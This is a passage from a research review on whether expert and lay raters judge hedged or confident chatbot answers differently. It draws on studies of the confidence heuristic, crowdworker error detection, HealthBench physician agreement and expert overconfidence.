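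Participants also checked confident advisers less. Among those who could buy feedback, 35% of people with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. The researchers assigned advisers at random, so the advisers' confidence caused this difference. People who never bought feedback were twice as persuaded by confident advisers as by unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42), while those who bought it were equally persuaded by both. This is weaker evidence, because participants chose whether to buy feedback, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. If raters behave the same way, they are more likely to believe a confident error and less likely to look it up.

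A lay rater with no time to search resembles the group without feedback, and one who loses paid time by searching resembles the group that had to pay for it. The match isn't exact, because participants who bought feedback got it only after committing to a final estimate, so it helped them judge how far to trust the adviser on later photographs. A rater who looks up an answer can use the result immediately, which should make checking more attractive.

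It is also unclear whether confidence affects preference ratings the way it affects credibility ratings or the way it affects persuasion. When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, confidence made advisers more persuasive but had no significant effect on how credible participants rated them. Sah and colleagues suggest that confidence may influence people without their being aware of it. A rater who compares two answers gives an explicit verdict, as participants did when they rated credibility, and confidence had a small advantage or none in those ratings. If preference ratings work the same way, that would fit the weak dislike of hedges in the preference data, although other explanations fit it too.

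These experiments test whether and when people without specialist knowledge favour confidence, but they don't test how experts rate answers. Free feedback told laypeople whether the answer was right, as an expert could, and this removed the advantage of confidence. But the feedback was always correct, whereas real experts can misjudge an answer. The gap between 95% and 30% confidence is also far wider than the gap between a plain statement and "I think".

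### Unsure speakers and uncertain answers

Even people who can't check an answer may object to only some expressions of doubt. Earlier experiments had mixed together how sure the adviser seemed and how much uncertainty the advice contained. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants.

In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games with help from advice based on betting markets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wordings. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think", and others simply predicted that the Chicago Cubs would win. Separately, the prediction itself could be stated as certain, as a 57% chance of a Cubs win, as the Cubs being "more likely" to win, or as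 a range such as 197 to 217 points.

Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure. They rated ranges, probabilities and "more likely" at least as highly as certain predictions, but disliked "probably" even from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. When participants had to choose, more than 80% picked an adviser who gave an approximate probability over one who gave a certain prediction, according to figures quoted in the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

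The pair followed this up in 2023 with *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. They measured whether people used the advice instead of asking them to rate it. Participants made their own forecast and saw another, usually from a statistical model. Half saw only the model's best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. The other half also learned that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, participants were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice when it came with the range, though the difference wasn't always significant.

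This limits what the confidence heuristic can explain. But "a 57% chance" also gives an idea of how close the game is likely to be, which "will win" does not, and the value of that information may have outweighed any dislike participants had of doubt. Sports fans also know that nobody can be certain who will win tonight, so a flat prediction may strike them as less credible. A question about the capital of Mauritania already has a settled answer, so a hedge reflects only what the speaker doesn't know. Gaertig and Simmons mostly studied future events, and their results may not carry over to factual questions like this one.

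Many of the hedges used to test language models are the type that participants disliked. Fein and colleagues tested reward models with "I'm not entirely sure", which closely resembles the opening that made participants think less of advisers. The reward models might have penalized "there is about a 60% chance that the answer is X" less, but the test didn't include that wording. Until someone tries it, evidence about "I'm not sure" is a poor guide to how raters or reward models treat uncertainty in general.

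Similarly, boosters such as "I am certain" can make a speaker sound less sure. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) compared claims of certainty with plain statements in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In the first study, participants imagined Alfred saying that one town was 50 miles away and Bruno saying he was certain that another town was 50 miles away. Alfred seemed more confident to 58% of them. People don't usually say they are certain that it is raining unless someone has questioned it, so "I am certain" can suggest that the matter is in dispute or that the speaker is relying on judgement. If raters hear boosters this way, the confidence heuristic itself would lead them to prefer plain statements, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' data.

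### The speaker's expertise and the rater's

Some research on "expertise and confidence" concerns the expertise of the person speaking rather than the person judging. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reported three experiments in which non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, and experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. They suggested that people take more interest in a source whose level of confidence is unexpected given its expertise.

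If that finding were solid, users who regard a chatbot as an expert would find it more persuasive when it hedged, and lay raters who see it the same way might reward hedging without knowing anything about the subject.

The finding did not replicate. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated the second of the three experiments, in which people read a restaurant recommendation. They had 1,018 participants, and a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data, a format called a registered report. Certainty made expert recommendations more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations, the reverse of the original result. For non-experts, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations in the same direction and not statistically significant.

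Across both kinds of source, expressing certainty increased persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations. If persuasion scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the confident version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the uncertain one about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Løhre and colleagues interpret this as support for the confidence heuristic regardless of the source's expertise. Their experiment did not test whether expert raters prefer hedging, because it varied what readers believed about the recommender but not their own knowledge of restaurants.

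## Do experts judge confident and hedged answers differently from lay raters?

An expert can choose a hedged answer without liking hedges. Suppose a geographer is asked which is the better answer to "What is the capital of Mauritania?", "It's Nouadhibou" or "I think it's Nouakchott". The geographer picks Nouakchott because Nouadhibou is the wrong city. A layperson who has heard of neither may pick Nouadhibou because that answer sounds surer. They disagree only because the geographer knows more about Mauritania. If the choice were between "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott", both might well choose the version without the hedge.

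There is decent evidence that experts notice more of the errors behind a confident tone than lay raters do. However, the hypothesis requires that experts prefer hedged wording where doubt is warranted. Evidence on this is scarce, and the most direct comparison of experts and laypeople found no clear difference in how they reacted to hedges.

### Scientists and laypeople rate the same hedges

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 experts to rate the credibility of 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medical journals on a five-point scale. Each participant saw every conclusion once, in one of three wordings. The plain version stated the finding as a general truth, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The past-tense version said only that statins reduced the risk. The hedged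 version used "might" or "the study suggests that".

Hedging lowered credibility by 0.14 points on average. This average covers all the raters, including two chatbots that took the same survey. The penalty was slightly smaller among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople, by 0.08 and 0.06 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. For psychologists, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

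$$0.084 \pm 1.96 \times 0.055 \approx -0.02 \text{ to } 0.19$$

If laypeople's penalty for hedging was close to the average of 0.14, psychologists may have disliked hedges slightly more than laypeople did, or may not have disliked them at all. The result suggests that any difference between the two groups is small, probably no more than a fifth of a point, but it doesn't prove that they react alike.

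Experts differed from laypeople more clearly on the other two wordings, the plain present tense and the past tense. Psychologists and biomedical researchers found the plain conclusions less credible than laypeople did, by 0.22 and 0.24 points. Switching to the past tense raised credibility more among experts than among laypeople, by 0.11 points for psychologists and 0.24 for biomedical researchers. "Statins reduced the risk" sounds as sure as "statins reduce the risk" but claims less, so these experts seem to have rewarded a narrower claim rather than a less certain one. A chatbot could narrow its claims in the same way without adding words like "maybe".

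Peters and colleagues consider two ways expertise might change how people read such sentences. Scientists may share so much background knowledge that they treat a plain conclusion as already qualified, so an explicit hedge adds little. Or they may be more alert to overreach, so wording should matter more to them. Participants also rated how widely each finding applied, and these ratings support the second possibility. Hedging lowered psychologists' ratings by 0.17 points more than laypeople's, and the past tense lowered them by 0.49 points more. Psychologists therefore took a hedge to limit the claim, but they didn't find the hedged claim significantly more credible.

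At the end of the survey, participants imagined a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect and chose the best way to report it. Among those who made a choice, the two groups largely agreed:

| Wording | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 65% | 63% |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 13% | 18% |
| "XYZ might be an effective treatment" | 13% | 10% |
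| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 7% | 4% |

Very few laypeople chose the most confident wording, which counts against the claim that lay raters favour confidence. It also seems inconsistent with the lower credibility of hedged conclusions, though Peters and colleagues note that the hedged conclusions included "might", which many participants thought too vague. It's unclear which measure better predicts how people would rate a chatbot. A rater comparing two answers sees both wordings, as in the closing question, but probably isn't thinking about how a scientist ought to report a study.

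The comparison also separates experts from laypeople only roughly. Anyone without a graduate degree counted as a layperson, and 179 of the 192 laypeople had a bachelor's degree. A quarter of the laypeople named psychology or biomedicine as their discipline. A master's degree was enough to count as an expert, and psychologists rated both medical and psychological findings. These factors would tend to shrink the differences between the groups.

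A more basic problem is that the researchers didn't vary how likely the conclusions were to be true. The experiment therefore tests whether experts judge hedges more favorably than laypeople do, but not whether experts prefer calibrated hedges.

One chatbot, ChatGPT-5, favored plain claims more than either human group did. It chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time and rated plain conclusions about one point higher for credibility than laypeople did. Developers who use a model like this instead of people to rank answers could reward unhedged claims more than human raters would.

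### Assertive text hides errors from crowdworkers

There is better evidence that a confident tone hides errors, at least from people who check quickly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested five language models on summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. The models received hidden instructions to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if they didn't know the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other versions of the instructions called for simple or complex language, or didn't specify a style.

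The researchers collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs, including quality checks. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a different group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each side found a factual error:

| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
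|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive text, where the researchers found the most. Judging by the rates each group reported, crowdworkers caught only about one in eleven errors in assertive text and a little over half in cautious text, even if every error they marked was real. The pattern was similar for outputs that misrepresented the user's request or the article being summarised. In assertive text, crowdworkers found this fault in 2.6% of outputs and the researchers in 19.3%.

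The figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%, so the samples are small. The researchers' percentages fit about 48 cautious outputs, 6 with factual errors, and 57 assertive ones, 14 with errors. That difference could be due to chance, so it's not certain that the assertive text was less accurate. If it was, length may be the reason, because cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers on assertive text is much less likely to be due to chance.

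The paper rightly puts "expert" in quotation marks when describing the researchers' annotations, since nothing suggests that the three had professional knowledge of the topics. They also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Their main advantage over the crowdworkers was probably care. The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs. Their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both texts for seven kinds of error. So the experiment compares careful checking with hurried checking. It also can't show which tone a careful checker would prefer, because the researchers reported no quality ratings of their own.

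Crowdworkers' first impressions seem to have affected their factual judgements too. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed answers under the wrong prompt. This made the answers irrelevant but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people form an overall opinion first and then judge the details to match.

When crowdworkers looked for specific errors before scoring quality, their scores reflected those errors more closely than the scores of people who rated quality alone. Asking lay raters to check facts first might therefore make up for a little of the expertise they lack, but not much if they miss most of the errors in assertive text.

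Rated assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. This doesn't establish that lay raters favour confidence, because the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which causes which. The rating form makes the correlation even harder to interpret, because it labelled the trait "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. A good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, whatever its tone.

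The instructions changed the content as well. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of one model, Command 52B, said that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Raters had good reason to give that answer a low score, more because it didn't answer the question than because it hedged.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also offers preliminary evidence about training. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere tuned on preference scores by another method. The models also differed in size, training data and developer, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, so the comparison is weak evidence about what caused the difference.

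### Reflective people and confident forecasters

Some people hold confidence against a speaker even when they aren't experts. Palmeira and Heath gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses short puzzles with tempting wrong answers to measure whether people question their first impressions. Low scorers took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain. The pattern appeared both when participants judged one forecaster and when they chose between several, on topics that included financial advice, product performance and sport.

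Reflective participants didn't object to confidence about near-certain outcomes, only to confidence that the situation didn't seem to warrant. This looks a lot like a preference for calibration. If so, a reflective rater might also accept a plain "It's Nouakchott", since a country's capital is usually easy to establish.

But reflection and subject knowledge are different, so an experiment on expertise would need to measure them separately. If a company hires doctors to rate answers and the ratings then favour hedging, the cause may be the doctors' tendency to reflect more than their medical knowledge. Reflection also differs from enjoying effortful thinking, which may be why students who enjoyed such thinking still tended to prefer Price and Stone's overconfident adviser.

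Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. A model might likewise seem more expert if it hedged only some of its claims rather than all of them equally. A rater comparing two short answers to a single question can't see this variation because each answer has only one level of confidence. Raters would have more chance to notice it in longer answers with several claims, or in whole conversations.

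### Doctors with different amounts of experience

Medical studies come closer to comparing raters by knowledge, although many of their "non-experts" are also doctors. None of the studies below varied hedging, so they provide evidence only about error detection and general preferences.

The clearest evidence on detecting inaccurate advice comes from *Do as AI say* (2021), in which physicians rated the quality of accurate and inaccurate advice. Radiologists, who had expertise in the task, rated inaccurate advice 1.00 points lower than accurate advice, while doctors from internal and emergency medicine rated it only 0.40 points lower. Since both groups were medically trained, the difference probably reflects knowledge of the specific task.

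Even expert raters can react to something other than accuracy, however. The radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it came from an AI than when it came from a human, while the other doctors showed no significant difference.

Better error detection doesn't always change which answer a rater prefers. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 questions that health professionals had sent to a hospital's drug information centre. Three doctors with different levels of experience compared the centre's replies with answers from ChatGPT 3.5:

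| Evaluator | Experience | Found errors in chatbot answers | Found errors in physicians' answers | Preferred the physicians' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% | 69 of 70 |
| Advanced | 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% | 68 of 70 |
| Expert | 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% | 70 of 70 |

The expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more in the chatbot's answers than the advanced evaluator did. Each level had only one evaluator, so these differences could reflect experience, personal strictness, or both. The expert also gave both sources lower marks for language, which suggests strictness played some part. The evaluators' agreement about which answers contained errors was too low to be reliable by the researchers' own standard.

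Yet they agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better. ChatGPT 3.5 made mistakes such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and a rater could prefer the other answer without catching every such mistake. In preference training, too, an expert's extra knowledge would affect the data only when it changes which answer is preferred, so it should matter most when the answers are close in quality. Chatbots have improved greatly since 2023, which probably makes such close comparisons more common.

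The study can't show whether the evaluators valued expressions of doubt, because it didn't score them separately. Acknowledging uncertainty or limits in the evidence was one of many items in its definition of quality. The evaluators also recognised nearly all the chatbot's answers as AI-written, so they may have been judging the source as well as the text.

Specialists sometimes rate answers more generously than non-specialists do. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025) collected 25 common questions from patients with inflammatory bowel disease and had both ChatGPT-4 and two specialists answer them. Six other specialists in the disease gave the answers an average of 4.32 out of 5, while six gastroenterologists without that specialism gave them 3.95. For accuracy alone, the averages were 4.44 and 3.96. Perhaps the specialists could recognise good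 answers and felt no need to score them cautiously. If so, experts might rate a confident answer higher than lay raters do when the experts know it is right.

This evidence is shaky because the paper's discussion contradicts its results. According to the discussion, the specialists were more critical and the non-specialists often gave higher scores, but the reported averages are higher for the specialists on all four qualities the doctors rated.

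In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the questions from 4,257 written consultations with cancer patients. A panel of three oncologists and a lay panel of 20 cancer patients then judged GPT-4's answers alongside the original physicians' replies.

On treatment decisions, the oncologists rated 96.9% of the chatbot's answers and 98.0% of the physicians' fully accurate. But the patients rated only 51% of the chatbot's answers at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the physicians'. On questions about symptoms or test results, the patients trusted both sources about equally.

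Fluent text evidently didn't persuade these patients on treatment decisions. But accuracy and trustworthiness are different measures, and the patients had all consulted oncologists by text before, so they may have known what a doctor's reply usually looks like. The panels also disagreed on empathy, which both of them rated. On treatment decisions, the oncologists gave the chatbot higher empathy scores than the physicians, while the patients strongly favoured the physicians.

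Before anyone rated the answers, Bai and colleagues removed the chatbot's disclaimers and its advice to seek professional help. This was a sensible way to hide which answers came from the chatbot, but it removed some of the cautious language that a study of hedging would need.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers can look for a preference for hedging by asking raters for their reasons. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* describes an earlier study by Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) that asked crowdworkers and subject experts to justify their scores for long answers. These explanations can show what raters think they value, but they are unlikely to reveal every bias, because a rater who trusts an answer for sounding sure may sincerely say that it seemed accurate.

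An experiment could avoid this problem by giving experts and laypeople the same answers in plain and hedged wordings, with some of the answers right and some wrong. Let $r$ be a group's average rating. The group's preference for calibrated hedging is then:

$$C = \bigl[r(\text{wrong, hedged}) - r(\text{wrong, plain})\bigr] - \bigl[r(\text{right, hedged}) - r(\text{right, plain})\bigr]$$

Suppose experts give a plain right answer 5 points, a hedged right answer 4, a hedged wrong answer 2 and a plain wrong answer 1. Hedging raises the score by one point when the answer is wrong and lowers it by one when the answer is right, so $C$ is 2. Laypeople who can't tell right from wrong might give every plain answer 4 and every hedged answer 3, which makes $C$ zero. $C$ is also zero for experts who spot every error but deduct the same amount for hedging whether the answer is right or wrong, like the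 geographer who chose Nouakchott only because it was correct. The hypothesis predicts a higher $C$ for experts than for laypeople.

Nobody appears to have measured this with chatbot answers. The experiment by Peters and colleagues comes closest, but if the published findings they used are broadly true, it covers only the part of the formula about right answers. Fein and colleagues wrote plain and hedged versions of right and wrong answers to test reward models. Researchers could show similar answers to people with and without training in the subject.

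A study comparing experts with lay raters would need several experts for each answer, because even experts disagree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts judged supportive messages and agreed with one another more than crowdworkers agreed with them. But the experts' agreement was generally higher on features visible in the text, such as questions inviting someone to say more, than on features that required guessing at intentions. Experts may therefore agree more on whether an answer hedges than on whether the hedge is warranted, because the text usually doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

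The choice of questions would matter too. When a question has a settled answer, an expert already knows whether the model's answer is right, so a hedge gives them no useful information. Experts might value hedging more on questions their field hasn't settled, such as which of two treatments works better for a rare condition. On these questions, the researchers could compare claims with strong and weak evidence instead of right and wrong answers.

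## Which kinds of hedging do experts value, and how far do they agree?

In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, experts reacted to "might" and "the study suggests" much as laypeople did. But neither phrase explains why a finding is doubtful, and a recent marking scheme for medical chatbots gives much more credit to hedges that do.

### Three hedges on one question

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have had a cough and a fever for five days, and asks whether it is pneumonia. The chatbot could hedge in at least three ways:

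- "I can't diagnose you, so please consult a doctor."
- "It might be pneumonia, but it's hard to be sure."
- "You probably have a chest infection. I can't rule out pneumonia without a chest X-ray, so see a doctor today and ask whether you need one."

The first reply is a generic disclaimer that would fit almost any medical question, so the user learns nothing about this one. It has no word like "might" or "perhaps", so a researcher counting hedges with a word list would probably miss it. The second reply expresses doubt about this diagnosis but gives no reason. The third names the missing fact and the next step.

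Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, offer a scale that separates these replies. Their rubric covers seven areas, including accuracy, safety and communication. For the way an answer expresses uncertainty, the scores are roughly as follows:

| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sounds certain about an ambiguous case and admits no limits |
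| 2 | Hedges generically, for example with "please consult a doctor" |
| 3 | Admits uncertainty and names its source, such as a missing chest X-ray |
| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is established from what is uncertain or missing |
| 5 | Separates established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions, explains the uncertainty and, where relevant, gives a next step or explains why nothing can settle the matter yet |

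The generic disclaimer gets a 2, one point more than false certainty. "It might be pneumonia" falls between 2 and 3 because it concerns this patient's illness but doesn't explain the doubt. The reply about the X-ray gets at least a 3, and possibly a 5 if the rater thinks it clearly enough separates what is probable from what is unresolved.

An expert can also check a specific hedge. If a chatbot says an X-ray would help settle the question, a doctor can judge whether that's true without knowing the eventual diagnosis. If the chatbot says only "it's hard to be sure", the doctor has to work out how sure anyone could be and then guess whether the chatbot meant the same thing.

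More hedging doesn't always earn a higher score. In an emergency, the top mark requires a clear instruction to get the right level of care, without hedging that could affect what the patient does. Raters also shouldn't give an answer credit just for listing several possible courses of action. Needless doubt is a problem in ordinary cases too. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* notes that underconfident doctors may order tests the patient doesn't need, while overconfident ones may stop considering other diagnoses too early.

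The rubric is evidence of what three researchers consider good hedging. Jiang and colleagues built it from existing medical and AI assessments, without a formal consensus exercise among clinicians, and they haven't yet tested whether different raters would give the same answer the same score. They also point out that a rater can't establish calibration from one case, because that requires many predictions with known outcomes.

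### How far physicians agree on HealthBench

HealthBench, a set of test conversations from OpenAI, involved many more experts. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the marking criteria for each conversation. The National Law Review reports 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation, and lists "responding under uncertainty" among HealthBench's seven themes. Criteria carry weights from -10 to +10, so a physician can deduct points for a needless hedge or award them for a useful one.

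Physicians also sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty involved. Some had none, and others had only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no settled answer. The rest had at least some reducible uncertainty, where the user had left out a relevant fact or phrased the question ambiguously. The three groups should probably get different kinds of answers. If a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight, the chatbot can ask for it. But asking the user more questions won't help when trials conflict about which of two treatments works better, so the chatbot can only explain the conflict.

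Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether a chatbot's answer met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Among the seven groups of criteria, disagreement was lowest for hedging (19.2%) and highest for seeking context from the user (30.0%).

Disagreement also depended on the kind of uncertainty:

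| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 28.0% |

The average of these figures, weighted by the number of cases, is 19.2%, so they probably describe the same cases as the hedging criteria. If so, physicians agreed about as often when medicine had no settled answer as when nothing was uncertain. They disagreed most when the user had left something out or been unclear. In those cases a chatbot can name a missing fact, which is the kind of hedge that Jiang and colleagues reward. Perhaps physicians agree that the fact is missing but disagree about whether the chatbot should ask for it first or give a provisional answer.

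The overall agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most answers passed. Physicians decided that the criterion was met in 77% of judgements. Two physicians who passed answers at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases:

$$2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 0.35$$

The actual figure of 22.5% is better than chance but far from full agreement. The low figure for hedging is harder to interpret because it depends on how many answers passed the hedging criteria. If 90% passed, for example, marking at random at that rate would produce 18% disagreement, slightly less than the physicians' 19.2%. Without the pass rate, the result doesn't establish that physicians agree especially well about hedging.

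Most of the variation in physicians' marks, 81.8%, came from the particular case or from chance. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% and differences between physicians only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient doctors don't account for the disagreement. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation in it, so clearer prompts would help only a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty, but the test was weak because they had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received.

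Disagreement among experts can indicate how much doubt an answer should express. *AcuityBench* (2026) used it this way to test models' judgments of how urgently patients need care. The researchers pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pooled answers matched the spread of expert opinion better than any single model's did, but the experts were still much more divided than the models. The models also leaned towards more urgent care than the experts recommended, so a model can give cautious advice while being too certain about it. However, the test measured the spread of the models' answers, not how sure they sounded.

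### What the current scores leave out

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 36.6 on a harder subset of the conversations. It scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that at least two physicians validated, and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a separate test for clinicians' uses.

These figures include an adjustment for length, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every extra 500 characters, so a 250-character hedge that names a missing test and a next step must earn more than about 1.5 points to improve the score.

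Without the adjustment, Astra scored 56.9. OpenAI's earlier unadjusted results were 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3, so most of the improvement came before Astra. OpenAI now believes the best models are approaching HealthBench's noise ceiling, beyond which inconsistent marking would hide further progress.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 that better health answers explain uncertainty without overstating confidence. The overall scores are a poor measure of whether Astra does this because they combine hedging with accuracy, completeness and everything else in the rubrics. The system card has no separate score for uncertainty.

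### Are experts good judges of confidence?

An expert has to know roughly how much doubt is warranted in order to reward a warranted hedge. But experts are often too sure that they know the truth, which psychologists call overprecision. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) reviews earlier research in which experts made more accurate predictions than novices but were also more confident, so the two groups were often similarly overprecise. For instance, a novice who is right 50% of the time and feels 70% sure is overconfident by 20 points, and so is an expert who is right 75% of the time and feels 95% sure.

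The problem seems to get worse on hard questions. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* describes a study by Meyer and colleagues in which doctors' excess confidence grew as cases got harder. The researchers had expected confidence to fall along with accuracy.

*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* found a similar pattern. On the easiest of seven cases, 70% of participants answered correctly, and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the hardest, 35% answered correctly, but average confidence was still 6.3. Some participants were students, so the result may understate how well experienced dentists judge their own answers.

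Overconfident experts could penalise the hedges that the hypothesis expects them to reward. Suppose a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right and the chatbot calls it "probable, about 70%". An expert who feels 90% sure of it may find the hedge unnecessary and prefer an answer that sounds more certain. If many raters are overconfident in this way, adding more experts won't correct the bias.

Some skilled people instead underestimate themselves. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 43 memory experiments with 2,406 participants. After studying each item, participants estimated how likely they were to remember it. Those who remembered more were slightly worse at telling which items they would remember (a correlation of -0.10), and they often remembered items they had expected to forget. The effect is tiny, and the study's "expert learners" were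 people who did well on memory tests, not professionals.

In *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons*, physicians overestimated probabilities below 60% and underestimated higher ones. Raters with the same tendency might accept too much confidence in doubtful answers and too much hedging in well-supported ones.

Prims and Moore note that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get it. Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who do. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. Police officers, however, become more confident with experience that they can detect lies, although they may wait years for a verdict that would show whether they were right. Many doctors are probably somewhere in between,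 since some patients return with a clear result and others never come back.

Feedback may not be enough to bring people's confidence into line with their accuracy if they lack the knowledge to use it. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* measured how much of the variation in interns' accuracy was associated with their confidence, where 0% means that confidence is useless as a guide to accuracy. On easy cases, the figure was 6% without feedback, 11% when interns received feedback on their performance and 22% when the feedback included information about the case. On difficult cases, it stayed between 1% and 2% whatever feedback they got. More experienced doctors might gain more from feedback, since interns are only beginning to develop expertise.

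All these studies concern people's confidence in their own judgements. Rating a chatbot's hedge is a different task, and experts may notice overconfidence in a chatbot more easily than in themselves. So this research is only indirect evidence against the claim that expert raters favour calibrated hedging. It suggests that developers should test raters' calibration before relying on it, for example by including questions with known answers.

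### Experts' unstated and shifting standards

Experts may also judge by standards they can't fully explain. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, give the same scores as each expert. Before any adjustment, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%, which suggests that the experts scored very differently.

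The researchers then edited the model using a few of each expert's scores and some information about the expert's background. Adding the expert's description of how they assigned scores made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by 13 percentage points in one case. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or that the descriptions, which they wrote after scoring the proposals, were rationalisations. A small model may also have made poor use of the extra text.

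About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved up or down by one point. The reported percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact figure means little. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar finding in medicine, where pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

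Lin and colleagues didn't study hedging, but their results bear on how finely a rubric can grade it. If raters using the scale from Jiang and colleagues also drifted by a point, they could still reliably tell a generic disclaimer that scores 2 from a full explanation that scores 5, but they would have trouble separating a 4 from a 5. Training on such small differences could teach a model to match one expert's mood on a particular day.

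### Specific and warranted hedging

The hypothesis that experts reward specific and warranted hedging fits the evidence better than the broader hypothesis that they reward hedging in general. A doctor following the rubric from Jiang and colleagues would give little credit for a disclaimer and would mark down a consequential hedge in an emergency. Peters and colleagues' finding that scientists prefer narrower claims also fits the more specific hypothesis.

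Most of the support comes from written standards in medicine. The business proposals suggest that experts' written standards can be a poor guide to the scores they give. Researchers could test separately whether doctors would choose the specific hedge by showing them the three pneumonia replies in pairs, with each reply rewritten to the same length.

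## Does hedged wording help readers who cannot check the answer?

A rating records whether someone approves of an answer, not whether the answer leads them to a more accurate belief or a better decision. If lay raters prefer confident answers, training on their ratings does them no harm unless they make better decisions with hedged ones.

To measure whether hedged wording helps readers, researchers give people a mixture of right and wrong answers and see which ones they accept. The experiments described here provide evidence on whether lay raters favour confidence and whether satisfying that preference helps them, but none involved training a model on different raters.

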